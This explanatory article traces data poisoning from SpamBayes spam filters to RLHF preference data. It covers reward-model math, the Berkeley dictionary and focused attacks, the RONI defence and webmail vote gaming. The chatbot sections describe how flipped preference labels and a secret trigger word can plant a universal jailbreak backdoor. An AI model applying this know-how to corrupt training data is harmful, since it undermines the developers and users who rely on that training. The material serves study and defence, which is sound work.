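# From poisoned spam filters to poisoned human preference data

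## How do spam filters and chatbots learn from other people's judgements?

Poisoning means corrupting a machine-learning system by tampering with its training data. The risk arises wherever outsiders supply that data, and spam filters and chatbots both rely heavily on outsiders. A spam filter learns from mail that anyone can send and from users who mark messages as spam or ham (legitimate email). A chatbot learns how to respond partly from people who compare two of its answers and record which is better. Security researchers were poisoning spam filters in experiments by 2008, and by 2023 other researchers were doing the same to the preference data used to train chatbots.

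Spam filters and chatbots differ greatly in size and purpose, but both learn through a similar loop. People judge examples, the software adjusts to those judgements, and its new behaviour affects what people see and judge next.

### The spam filter's loop

A statistical spam filter is trained on messages labelled spam or ham (legitimate mail), and it records how often each word appears in each category. When a new message arrives, the filter combines the records for its words into a single score and uses that score to sort the message.

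Spam changes, so the counts become outdated. The manual page for *sa-learn*, the training tool of the long-running open-source filter SpamAssassin, advises users to start with at least 1,000 messages each of spam and legitimate mail and to keep adding fresh ones. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) assumes an organisation that retrains its filter about once a week on all the mail its staff receive. Each week's training set therefore includes whatever strangers sent the staff the week before.

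Each training message also needs a label. According to SpamAssassin, sorting the mail by hand gives the best results but takes the most work. Many users only correct mistakes. In the web version of SpamBayes, a free filter that had been downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2008, the user sees a list of recent messages with the filter's guess, spam or ham, already ticked. The user only has to "correct the odd mistake", as SpamBayes' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) put it. A user who skims the list and submits it therefore approves the filter's guesses as training labels, including any wrong ones left uncorrected.

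By default, SpamAssassin trains its statistical learner without anyone labelling messages by hand. It adds up points from a large set of hand-written rules, then gives the learner any message that scores below 0.1 as ham and any message that scores above 12.0 as spam. A spam example must also get at least 3 points from its header and 3 from its body. The total excludes the learner's own score, so the labels come only from the rules. A purer form of self-training would train the learner on its own classifications. SpamAssassin does not support this because its developers' experiments strongly indicated that it works badly. According to the manual, it is safe only if the user corrects the errors afterwards.

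Self-training matters for poisoning because it lets spammers influence the labels a filter learns from. A spammer can't label messages in someone else's mail program, but does decide what a message contains, and auto-learning bases the label on the contents. If a bland message triggered no rules, the filter would train on it as ham without anyone having read it.

The weekly retraining on all mail is not very realistic for SpamBayes as many people used it at home. Tony Meyer, answering a user on the project's mailing list, wrote that the program did no automatic training, though it did learn when the user pressed the buttons for deleting or recovering spam (Meyer (2005), in *Odd behavior with messages*). The plug-in for Microsoft Outlook likewise did not train on all incoming mail. Nelson and colleagues argued that a user who labels by hand will still label the attack mail as spam, because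 it is spam, and that even where a user trains only on the filter's mistakes, an attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. The first argument is solid for anyone who trains on most of the spam they receive, but Nelson and colleagues did not test the second.

### The chatbot's loop

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which does not make it good at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, after only this training. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model correctly continues with George W. Bush, but then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the protection of plant varieties.

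Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes such a model toward answers that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and began with supervised tuning, in which the contractors wrote good answers and the model learned to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts. This step produced the first version of the policy, the usual name for the language model that writes the answers.

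The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers, from best to worst, for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into pairs, so four answers give 6 preference comparisons and nine give 36. A preference comparison records only which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better, not why or by how much.

From these records the engineers trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Turning "A beat B" into numbers takes an assumption about how preferences relate to scores, and the standard choice is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

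P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is about 73%, and if A is two points ahead, about 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every reward would change nothing, and engineers can set the zero point anywhere.

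Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For one comparison, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

and the engineers average it over all the comparisons. The formula also shows how a false comparison does its work. Suppose the reward model already scores a good answer two points above a bad one. An honest record adds only about 0.13 to the loss, and the training step it causes is small. If somebody reverses the label, the same pair adds about 2.13, and the pull on the gap between the two scores is roughly seven times as strong, in the wrong direction. Nothing in the loss separates a lie from a useful surprise.

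A dishonest label would also be hard to spot among the honest ones. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, a rate they considered high for such a difficult task. When they trained reward models on four groups of labelers and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time. Most recipients would usually agree on whether a message is spam, but a labeler who picks the less popular of two chatbot answers may just have different taste.

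In the last step the engineers tune the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would drive the policy toward whatever odd text happens to score well, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting. The policy is to maximise the average of

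r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the current policy gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the supervised model it started from. The number β sets how strict the penalty is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from settling on a single high-reward answer.

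This stage uses no human labels. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts for it, and the reward model scored all the answers. A reward model with a planted error repeats the error on every answer where it applies, with no further work by the attacker. But *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) points out that the attacker can no longer choose or label the answers. For the attack to work, the error also has to survive a second round of training.

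The engineers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process. Most of OpenAI's comparisons for InstructGPT came from the supervised models, and only some from models already tuned by PPO, so OpenAI repeated the process less often than engineers who retrain a spam filter every week.

### Shorter routes from preferences to policy

PPO is slow and can be unstable, and two later methods do without the separate reward model. One is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues. For any reward function, the policy that does best on the objective above is the starting model with the probability of each answer multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for the reward gives β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because Bradley-Terry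 uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Engineers can then replace r in the loss with the remaining expression and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) drops the pairs as well, and needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose work on how people weigh gains and losses inspired its formula. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *KTO* that it matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and they argue that such votes are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons. Webmail users give a very similar kind of vote when they mark a message as "not spam".

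DPO and KTO treat suspicious labels differently. DPO gives a comparison more weight the more strongly the policy's implied scores contradict it, so a flipped label has a large effect on a confident model. In KTO, an example's influence fades toward zero as its implied reward becomes extreme in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may help with noisy data, because a "good" answer that the model scores as terrible may well be mislabelled, but they add that the model may also fail to learn from examples that are hard but correct. Their argument is about accidental noise. An attacker could presumably choose answers that the model scores as neither very good nor very bad, since those labels would still influence training.

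RLHF is no longer the whole of this stage of training. In a November 2026 version of the book, Lambert describes it as one part of post-training, alongside supervised tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference data mostly governs style and subtle qualities that are hard to measure, and there is no answer key for these qualities that would expose a false judgement.

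### Three ways to poison the data

An attacker can make the content of a training example deceptive while leaving its label true. The 2008 attacks on SpamBayes worked this way, although people often group them with label flipping. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but not its header, and that the victim would always train on the message as spam. That label was correct, but the message contained ordinary words that the filter then learned to associate with spam. Checking the training set for wrong labels would not have revealed the attack.

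A label flip reverses the judgement without changing the content, so that spam is labelled as ham, or the worse of two answers is marked as the better. The attacker needs access to the labelling, which spammers often lack. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson et al., 2010) notes that defenders can sometimes safely assume the attacker does not choose the label, for instance when people label the data carefully by hand. *Exploiting machine learning to subvert your spam filter* (Nelson et al., 2008), which describes the SpamBayes attacks, assumes that attack mail is always labelled as spam. It treats this as a handicap for the attacker, and suggests that attack mail labelled as ham could do more, including getting spam into the inbox.

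Injection adds new examples to the training data. The attacker in Rando and Tramèr is a paid annotator who writes new prompts that ask for something harmful and contain a secret trigger word, then falsely marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. As an easy way to simulate this, the researchers took existing comparisons, added the trigger to the prompts and swapped the labels. The categories overlap a little, since a spammer who sends deceptive mail also adds new examples to the training set. It is useful to ask which parts of an example the attacker controls. The spammer of 2008 wrote the content but did not control the label, while the dishonest annotator writes the prompt and sets the label but leaves the answers to the model.

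### The Berkeley taxonomy

The standard vocabulary for classifying such attacks comes from the group at the University of California, Berkeley, that attacked SpamBayes. Barreno and colleagues place each attack on three independent axes, giving eight classes.

Influence refers to whether the attacker changes the training data. Causative attacks do, and they include every kind of poisoning. Exploratory attacks leave the filter unchanged and look for gaps in it, as when a spammer replaces a telltale word with a rarer synonym.

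The type of security violation depends on which mistake the attacker wants the system to make. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system. A spammer might send innocent-looking messages made of the same words as a planned advertisement, so that the retrained filter lets the advertisement through. An availability attack makes the system block what it should accept, and a filter that throws away legitimate mail soon becomes useless to its owner.

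The specificity of an attack ranges from targeted to indiscriminate, and Barreno and colleagues describe this axis in particular as a spectrum. In a targeted attack, a company might try to stop a customer from seeing one rival's bid, whereas an indiscriminate attack would affect all of the customer's legitimate mail.

Under this scheme, the SpamBayes attacks were causative availability attacks, one targeted and one indiscriminate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) reports that the known real-world attacks on spam filters tended instead to be exploratory integrity attacks, in which spammers disguised their messages and left the training data alone. The paper also adds privacy as a third type of violation, in which attackers use a system's responses to work out confidential facts about its training data.

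The scheme assumes a classifier that sorts inputs into harmful and benign. A chatbot does not quite do that, but most of the scheme still applies. A cleverly worded prompt that gets a trained model to misbehave is an exploratory attack, and a false comparison in the training data is a causative one. Training a model to give harmful answers resembles an integrity attack, and training it to refuse reasonable requests resembles an availability attack. Specificity fits less well. The backdoor that Rando and Tramèr tried to plant is meant to work on any harmful request, which makes it indiscriminate, but only for someone who knows the trigger. For everyone else, the model should behave normally.

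## How could a spammer turn SpamBayes against legitimate mail?

The Berkeley attacks used spam full of ordinary words to make SpamBayes block legitimate mail. The spammer succeeds if the user gets tired of retrieving the blocked mail and turns the filter off.

People had tried this before 2008. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published attempts to poison word-counting filters, most of which aimed to get spam delivered. The exception was a 2004 study by Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test mail. In two tests, the share of mail classed as spam that was actually spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. Graham-Cumming also tried an attack himself, flooding a filter with one-word spam messages to dilute its evidence. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 of 3,417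 real spam messages through, and he concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable".

The Berkeley group needed only about a hundred emails to do serious damage to SpamBayes because of how the filter uses word counts to classify mail.

### From word counts to a verdict

SpamBayes first splits a message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and header lines. It notes only whether a token occurs in a message, so using a word fifty times in one email counts no more than using it once. For each word w, it then computes a raw score from the training mail:

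P(w) = spam share / (spam share + ham share)

A word's spam share is the fraction of training spam that contains it, and its ham share is the same fraction for ham. If a filter is trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, a word that occurs in 5 of the spam messages (0.1%) and 50 of the ham messages (1%) gets a score of 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.09, which is fairly strong evidence of ham.

Raw scores are unreliable for words that the filter has rarely seen. A word that has appeared once in spam and never in ham would score exactly 1. As the SpamBayes developer Tim Peters explained on the project's mailing list, a single score of 0 or 1 would settle the verdict whatever the other words suggested (Peters (2003), in *Give up on experimental_ham_spam_imbalance_adjustment?*). SpamBayes therefore blends the raw score with a neutral 0.5:

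f(w) = (s × 0.5 + n × P(w)) / (s + n)

where n is the number of training messages that contain the word and s is the weight of the neutral score. Peters gives s as 0.45. The lead author of the Berkeley attacks puts the default at 1 in his doctoral thesis (Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*). With a weight of 0.45, the word seen once in spam scores 0.84 instead of 1, while the word seen in 55 messages stays at 0.09. Smoothing keeps one stray message from having too much influence, but it does little against a hundred of them.

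SpamBayes judges a new message by at most 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores scores between 0.4 and 0.6. A word it has never seen scores 0.5, so gibberish doesn't affect the verdict. Peters (2003) says in *Back to language issue (long)* that without that cut-off, spammers could exploit the filter.

The filter then combines the scores with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling the results of independent tests. Suppose the n scores were only random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then −2 times the sum of their natural logarithms would follow a known distribution, chi-squared with 2n degrees of freedom. SpamBayes calculates

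S = the chance that a chi-squared value exceeds −2 Σ ln f(w)

H = the chance that a chi-squared value exceeds −2 Σ ln(1 − f(w))

I = (1 + S − H) / 2

Many strong ham words push S toward 0, and many strong spam words push H toward 0. The message score, I, therefore runs from 0 for clear ham to 1 for clear spam. By default, SpamBayes files a message as ham if I is at most 0.15 and as spam if I is above 0.9. It marks anything in between as "unsure".

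The middle category exists because an earlier scoring formula rarely produced scores near the middle, and sometimes gave a message an extreme score in the wrong direction. Under the chi-squared method, a message scores near 0.5 if it has strong signs of both spam and ham, or if it resembles nothing in the training mail. SpamBayes' *Background Reading* gives the example of the first advertising email from a company the user does business with.

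Small changes in word scores can reverse the verdict because the evidence adds up across words. If a message has ten words that count as evidence and each scores 0.09, the message score I is about 0.0002, which is ham. If each scores 0.67, I is about 0.83, which is unsure, and if each scores 0.91, I is above 0.999, which is spam.

### What a hundred attack emails do to a word

Nelson and colleagues assume that the victim will train the filter on email the attacker sends, which they call the contamination assumption. The attacker controls only the body of these emails, and they are always labeled as spam. A later book chapter, *Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009), adds an attack that gets spam into the inbox.

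Suppose the attacker sends 100 emails that contain the word from the example above. The filter now has 5,100 spam messages, and 105 of them contain the word. The word's spam share rises from 0.1% to about 2.1% while its ham share stays at 1%, so its score rises from 0.09 to 0.67. The filter now treats the word as evidence of spam rather than of legitimate mail, even though the victim's legitimate mail hasn't changed.

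The scores of rarer words change more. A word in 10 ham messages and 1 spam message also starts with a raw score of 0.09, but the same 100 emails raise it to 0.91. Nine emails would be enough to bring it to the neutral point, compared with about 45 for the first word. The score of a very common word hardly changes. A word in 2,000 ham messages and 500 spam messages goes only from 0.20 to 0.23.

The attack mostly affects words of medium or low frequency, such as names, places and technical terms, which are also some of the best evidence that a message is legitimate. But each rare word appears in few future messages, so an attacker who targets only a handful will usually pick words that don't appear. In his thesis, Nelson attributes the weakness to SpamBayes's design. It scores each word separately and classifies a message using only the words present in it, so the scores of rare words rest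 on little data.

The developers knew that a single message could sharply change a word's score. Peters described a filter trained on 30,000 ham messages and only 100 spam messages, in which the word "fudge" had appeared in 100 of the ham and none of the spam. One spam message containing the word would raise its score from 0.002 to 0.75. SpamBayes had an optional adjustment that reduced such jumps when the training mail was badly unbalanced, but Peters wanted users to try switching it off because people with unbalanced mail kept training the filter on its mistakes and got frustrated when nothing seemed to change. He saw the big jump as useful because a user who corrected the filter once would not have the same trouble with "fudge" again, but the same quick response also helps an attacker.

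### Why the best attack uses every likely word

How should an attacker choose the words? Nelson and colleagues represent what the attacker knows as a list of probabilities, p, one for each word that might appear in the victim's next legitimate message. The attacker wants the set of words, a, that makes the expected score of that message as high as possible:

maximise over a the average of I(m) when m is drawn from p

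SpamBayes makes it easy to choose the best words for the attack emails, a problem that could otherwise be very hard because there are so many possible word sets. For a fixed number of attack emails, adding one word to them doesn't change the score of any other word. Raising a word's score also never lowers a message's score, at least in the simplified version of the filter that the argument uses. Adding a word can therefore only help the attacker or have no effect, so the attacker has no reason to leave any word out.

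SpamBayes uses only the 150 most telling words in a message and skips those with scores near 0.5, so raising one word's score can occasionally change which words count and lower the message's total score. In the thesis, Nelson therefore calls the attack optimal for a relaxed version of the problem and says an exact solution would require knowing the future message.

Two attacks follow from this, depending on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail has to treat every word as equally likely to appear in it, and so should include them all. No email can contain every possible string of characters, so the dictionary attack uses an English dictionary as a rough substitute. An attacker who knows exactly which message is coming can use the focused attack, which needs only the words in that message. Extra words wouldn't weaken the attack, but they would make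 the emails longer and easier to notice. The company that wants to hide a rival's bid, for instance, would fill its spam with the names of the rival, its products and its staff.

Most real attackers would know something in between. They might know the victim's trade and its jargon, or just that email uses less formal language than a dictionary. Nelson and colleagues tested the latter by replacing the dictionary with a list of the most common words on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The list included slang and common misspellings.

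### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues ran their experiments on the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails. Its legitimate mail comes largely from Enron, the energy company whose internal email became public after its collapse. The researchers drew inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and trained SpamBayes with and without attack emails. They then tested it on messages they had held back. Each dictionary email contained the whole word list, either 98,568 words from the Aspell spelling dictionary or the 90,000 most frequent words on Usenet.

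With 101 attack emails in the training set, about 1% of the messages, SpamBayes misfiled 36% of legitimate mail under the Usenet version of the attack. Nelson repeated the experiment for his thesis and got 37%. SpamBayes misfiled 18% when the attack used the Aspell dictionary, and 19% when it used the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words, a list about a quarter as long. In a simulated attack that included every possible token, it misfiled 96%.

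The gap between 37% and 96% roughly shows how much words missing from general lists protect the victim. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, whose work inspired SpamBayes, argued that spammers could not guess the especially innocent words in each person's mail, such as the names of friends and terms from work. Graham was writing about spammers trying to get their own messages through, as Graham-Cumming recounts. His argument still partly holds against the dictionary attack, but the attacker can do a lot of damage without those words.

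These figures count a message as misfiled if the filter marks it either spam or unsure. Nelson and colleagues consider unsure nearly as bad as spam, because the user then has to search through a lot of doubtful mail. Barreno and colleagues reported the two labels separately in a smaller experiment, using inboxes of about 1,000 messages, of which 1% were attack emails. The Usenet attack sent 24% of legitimate mail to spam and 29% to unsure, up from almost none and 2.5% before the attack. The total of 53% suggests that small inboxes may be more exposed, although Nelson and colleagues found little difference between training sets of 2,000 and 10,000 messages.

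Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter at this level of error. They did not test this on users, but it seems reasonable, because few people would put up with losing a quarter of their real mail to the spam folder.

But the attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet emails held about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original inbox, and the Aspell emails held 7 times as many. Each Usenet attack email was therefore more than 300 times as long as an average message, so nobody reading one would take it for normal mail.

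### The focused attack

A focused attack can use emails of normal length. In the 2008 experiments, Nelson and colleagues targeted 20 legitimate messages and assumed that the attacker would guess each word in a target with a fixed probability. When that probability was 30%, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. With a probability of 50% and only 100 attack emails in an inbox of 5,000, the filter misfiled the target 32% of the time.

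The paper misreports the size of the attack in the first of these results. It describes 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but the inbox held 5,000 messages, so 300 emails would be 6% and 16% would be 800 emails. The experiments ran from 2% to 50% in steps of two percentage points, which includes both 6% and 16%, so either the count or the percentage could be wrong. A month later, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) repeated both figures alongside a new inbox of 10,000 messages, of which 300 would be 3%.

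In his 2010 thesis, Nelson dropped the figure and reported a revised experiment with 10,000 messages. The attacker now knew a fixed share of each target's words, so some attacks no longer had many more words than others by chance. Every target also had more than 100 tokens. The results were stronger. When the attacker knew half the words and sent 101 emails, making up 1% of the inbox, the filter misfiled the target over 90% of the time. Nelson considers this the more accurate test. Leaving out short messages probably also helped the attacker, since a longer target has more words to attack, and the result may not hold for a two-line note.

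Barreno and colleagues provide the clearest numbers on the attacker's knowledge. They ran 35 focused attacks on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with attack emails making up 1%.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target filed as ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

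With only about ten emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the verdict on 70% of the targets, which is close to the original claim. But SpamBayes labeled nearly all of those targets unsure rather than spam. If the victim's mail program leaves unsure messages in the inbox, or if the victim checks the unsure folder, the rival's bid still arrives. To send most targets to the spam folder, the attacker needed to know nearly all the words, which would be realistic mainly for messages that follow a template.

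Partial knowledge works as well as it does because the attack raises the spam scores of words in the attack emails much more than it lowers the scores of words the attacker failed to guess. Those missed words' scores fall because each attack email adds to the total amount of spam, so the words appear in a smaller share of it. In the earlier example, the score of a word left out of 100 attack emails would fall from 0.091 to 0.089.

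### Limits on what the filter learns

A filter could simply refuse to learn from a 90,000-word email. Justin Mason, who had worked on the 2004 attack, suggested something similar in *interesting paper* (Mason, 2008), the post in which he told the SpamBayes mailing list about the Berkeley paper. He wondered how big the attack messages had to be and proposed limiting the number of tokens the filter trains on per message.

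Nelson agrees that legitimate messages in the test corpus were short, with fewer than 1% having more than 5,000 tokens. He objects that the corpus had lost many of its attachments, so real mail may be longer, and that an attacker could split the dictionary across several emails. That is true, but with a limit of 5,000 tokens, the Usenet list would need 18 emails to do the work of one. The 101 emails would become about 1,800, or some 15% of the training set instead of 1%. A limit would therefore make the attack much less alarming, though it would not stop it. It would do nothing against a focused attack, whose emails are not longer than ordinary ones.

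In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd proposed another way to limit the attack. The filter could ignore common words, or it could give any word an attacker might guess a score closer to 0.5, so that the word carried little weight. Graham-Cumming describes the idea without testing it. Against an attacker with a 90,000-word list, the filter would have to ignore or discount most of the language and rely on names, private jargon and headers.

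### Reject On Negative Impact

A defender can judge a message by its effect on the filter rather than by its contents. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) trains a small filter twice, once with the suspect message and once without, and compares how well the two versions sort other mail. If the message makes the filter clearly worse, the defender leaves it out of the training set.

In the first test, Nelson and colleagues measured the effect of a suspect message using 20 training messages and 50 validation messages drawn at random, and averaged the result over five such draws. They tested 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, 15 times each. Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly filed ham messages by at least 6.8 on average. The most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4, so any cut-off between the two figures caught all the attack emails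 and rejected no ordinary spam.

The group called this small test preliminary. About half of the 50 validation messages were ham, and training on even one ordinary spam message could stop the filter from recognizing more than a sixth of that ham, which shows how unstable a filter trained on 20 messages is. It was also easy to find a working cut-off once the results were known.

Barreno and colleagues tested the defence properly two years later, using inboxes of about 1,000 messages and training and validation sets of 100 messages each. To set the cut-off, they measured the effects of 50 known messages and rejected any suspect message whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median. RONI again caught every dictionary email, all of which were more than five standard deviations from the median.

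RONI also rejected 2.8% of ordinary ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Without those messages in its training data, the filter correctly delivered 95% of ham, down from 97%, but caught 87% of spam, up from 80%. Barreno and colleagues suggest that some innocent messages resemble attack mail and do the filter more harm than good. Training took roughly a hundred times as long, although they had not tried to speed up the code. They also warn that RONI may slow down learning, because a new kind of spam can appear to harm a filter trained only on older kinds.

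RONI mostly failed against focused attacks. In the first test, it could not distinguish the attack emails from ordinary spam. In the larger test, it removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew every word. Even then, 66% of the target emails went to spam, compared with 86% without the defence, and only 21% were classified as ham.

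RONI misses focused attacks because it measures how an email affects the filter's accuracy on a sample of validation mail. A dictionary email damages the scores of thousands of words, so the harm shows up in almost any sample. A focused email targets one message that has not arrived yet. If that message contains unusual words, the filter can learn to block it and still sort every validation message correctly. The attack is slightly easier to detect when the attacker correctly guesses more of the message's words, because the attack email then contains more everyday words that also occur in other mail. A defender who knew which message was at risk could put a similar one in the validation set, but usually only the attacker knows that.

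These tests did not explore a further limit of RONI, which is that it needs messages the defender already trusts, both to train the small filters and to judge them. If an attacker has been at work for months, some of those messages may be poisoned too. RONI also judges messages one at a time, so an attacker who split a dictionary into many small pieces might keep each piece below the cut-off.

### Dynamic thresholds

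The other defence leaves the poisoned scores as they are and adjusts the filter's thresholds. An attack that raises the scores of legitimate mail tends to raise the scores of spam too. If spam still scored higher than legitimate mail, the filter could separate them again by moving its thresholds from 0.15 and 0.9 to where the two groups now divide.

To find those points, Nelson and colleagues split the training mail in half, trained SpamBayes on one half and used it to score the other. For each possible threshold t they calculated

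g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

which is the share of spam among the messages on the wrong side of the line. They set the lower threshold where g was 0.05, so that little spam would pass as ham, and the upper threshold where it was 0.95, so that little ham would end up as spam. A second version used 0.10 and 0.90.

The defence protected legitimate mail. At every level of the dictionary attack, the filter sent no ham to the spam folder and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up just 1% of the inbox. A user who keeps unsure messages in the inbox would see nearly all the spam, which is close to what the attacker wanted.

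A likely explanation is that message scores cannot go above 1. Most spam already scores close to 1 before the attack and has little room to rise, while the attack raises ham scores from near 0 until the two groups begin to overlap and no choice of thresholds can separate them. Nelson and colleagues concluded that the defence did not separate ham from spam adequately, and planned to try other settings. They later concentrated on RONI.

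### Did spammers use these attacks?

Other filters had the same weakness as SpamBayes. According to Nelson, the spam filter in Mozilla's Thunderbird email program, the learning component of SpamAssassin, and BogoFilter all use essentially the same algorithm as SpamBayes, and differ mainly in how they split messages into tokens. SpamAssassin should suffer less, because it also uses hand-written rules to classify messages.

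Spammers do not seem to have made much use of such attacks. In April 2008 Mason wrote that the Berkeley attack was very similar to the one from 2004, and that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. He still thought RONI might be worth adding to SpamBayes. Spammers may have had little interest in a dictionary attack because it gives the attacker no advantage over other spammers. If a victim switches off the filter, every spammer's mail gets through, and the attacker has to do the work again for the next victim.

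Nelson, however, thought someone might have tried to attack his colleagues' filters. His thesis reproduces four messages that these colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, made up of strings of unrelated words. Three contained many rare words of the kind a dictionary attack would use. The fourth repeated a small set of common words, perhaps to get around a SpamAssassin rule against messages with too many different words. He saw nothing on the scale needed to poison a large webmail service such as Gmail, Hotmail or Yahoo Mail.

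## Have spam filters been attacked with false labels?

Spammers were attacking large webmail services with false labels by 2011. Webmail providers let users correct the filter by marking a message in the junk folder as "not spam", so anyone who controls an account can submit a false label without sending emails full of dictionary words. The motive is also clearer than for a dictionary attack, since a false "not spam" vote helps to deliver the spammer's own mail.

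This practice, called vote gaming, lets the attacker control the label, which the spammer in the SpamBayes experiments could not do. A spammer with webmail accounts can send a message to them and mark it as not spam when the filter puts it in the junk folder. Because the provider pools its users' votes, a false vote in one mailbox can affect what arrives in all the others.

### Votes from stolen accounts

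Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) introduced the term in *Spam or ham?* and looked for the attack in four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. Spammers were using bots (automated programs) to control many compromised accounts. The bots used these accounts both to send spam and to vote "not spam" on spam that came in. A provider will block an internet address that draws many complaints, but enough "not spam" votes can delay the block and let the address keep sending spam.

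Ramachandran and colleagues argue that existing methods could not detect this. A compromised account usually has a real owner and an ordinary history, and a few wrong votes look much like carelessness. Their method uses clustering, which groups accounts that behave alike, so it can flag an account for resembling many others even if nothing that account did was unusual. The method found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They report that it was nearly ten times as effective as the clustering methods then used to find bots that send spam from stolen accounts.

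Even a rate of 0.17% can mean that many people are wrongly suspected. If it is the share of honest accounts that the method flags, as is usual, then screening ten million honest accounts would produce 17,000 false alarms. These would hardly matter if the provider only ignored the suspects' votes, since the owners would never notice, but they would make the method a poor basis for closing accounts.

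### Microsoft's suit against Boris Mizhen

A spammer can also open new accounts instead of stealing them. In June 2010, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen of Connecticut and several others in federal court in Seattle under the CAN-SPAM Act, the US law on commercial email. *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), Microsoft's announcement of the suit, described what the company believed to be one of the largest spam attacks ever on Hotmail, its free webmail service. Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam by hand as legitimate.

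The complaint alleged that up to 200,000 messages a day were moved from junk folders to inboxes, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*. An associate of Mizhen then allegedly contacted Microsoft and argued that the messages could not be spam, because statistics showed that users were moving them out of junk folders. Microsoft accepted this and unblocked the mail. If the complaint is right, the false votes influenced Microsoft's staff as well as its software.

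*Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (Claburn, 2010) reported that one defendant allegedly created verified Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand. The website Decaptcher.com offered to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop programs from opening accounts, for as little as $2 per thousand. The complaint also accused the defendants of enrolling under false pretences in two Microsoft services that give bulk senders data about their mail, which would have helped them see whether the votes were working.

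This account comes from only one side. Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment, and it is unclear how the suit ended. He had settled an earlier Microsoft suit, filed in 2003, by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop spamming Hotmail users, but that settlement is not evidence about the votes. Courts seldom weigh the evidence in suits of this kind. In a fact sheet, Microsoft (2007) reported that of its 128 US lawsuits against spammers up to that point, 48 were settled, 42 were dismissed with no judgment or settlement, 35 had default or agreed judgments, and only 3 had summary judgments, in which a judge decides without a trial.

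Microsoft's admission that it had unblocked the spam itself makes the complaint more believable, because a company is unlikely to invent something so embarrassing. However, the admission also helped Microsoft show that the scheme did harm. Virus Bulletin (2010), a trade publication on malware and spam, treated the case as a warning to developers whose filters learn from users' clicks.

### Campaigns against Gmail

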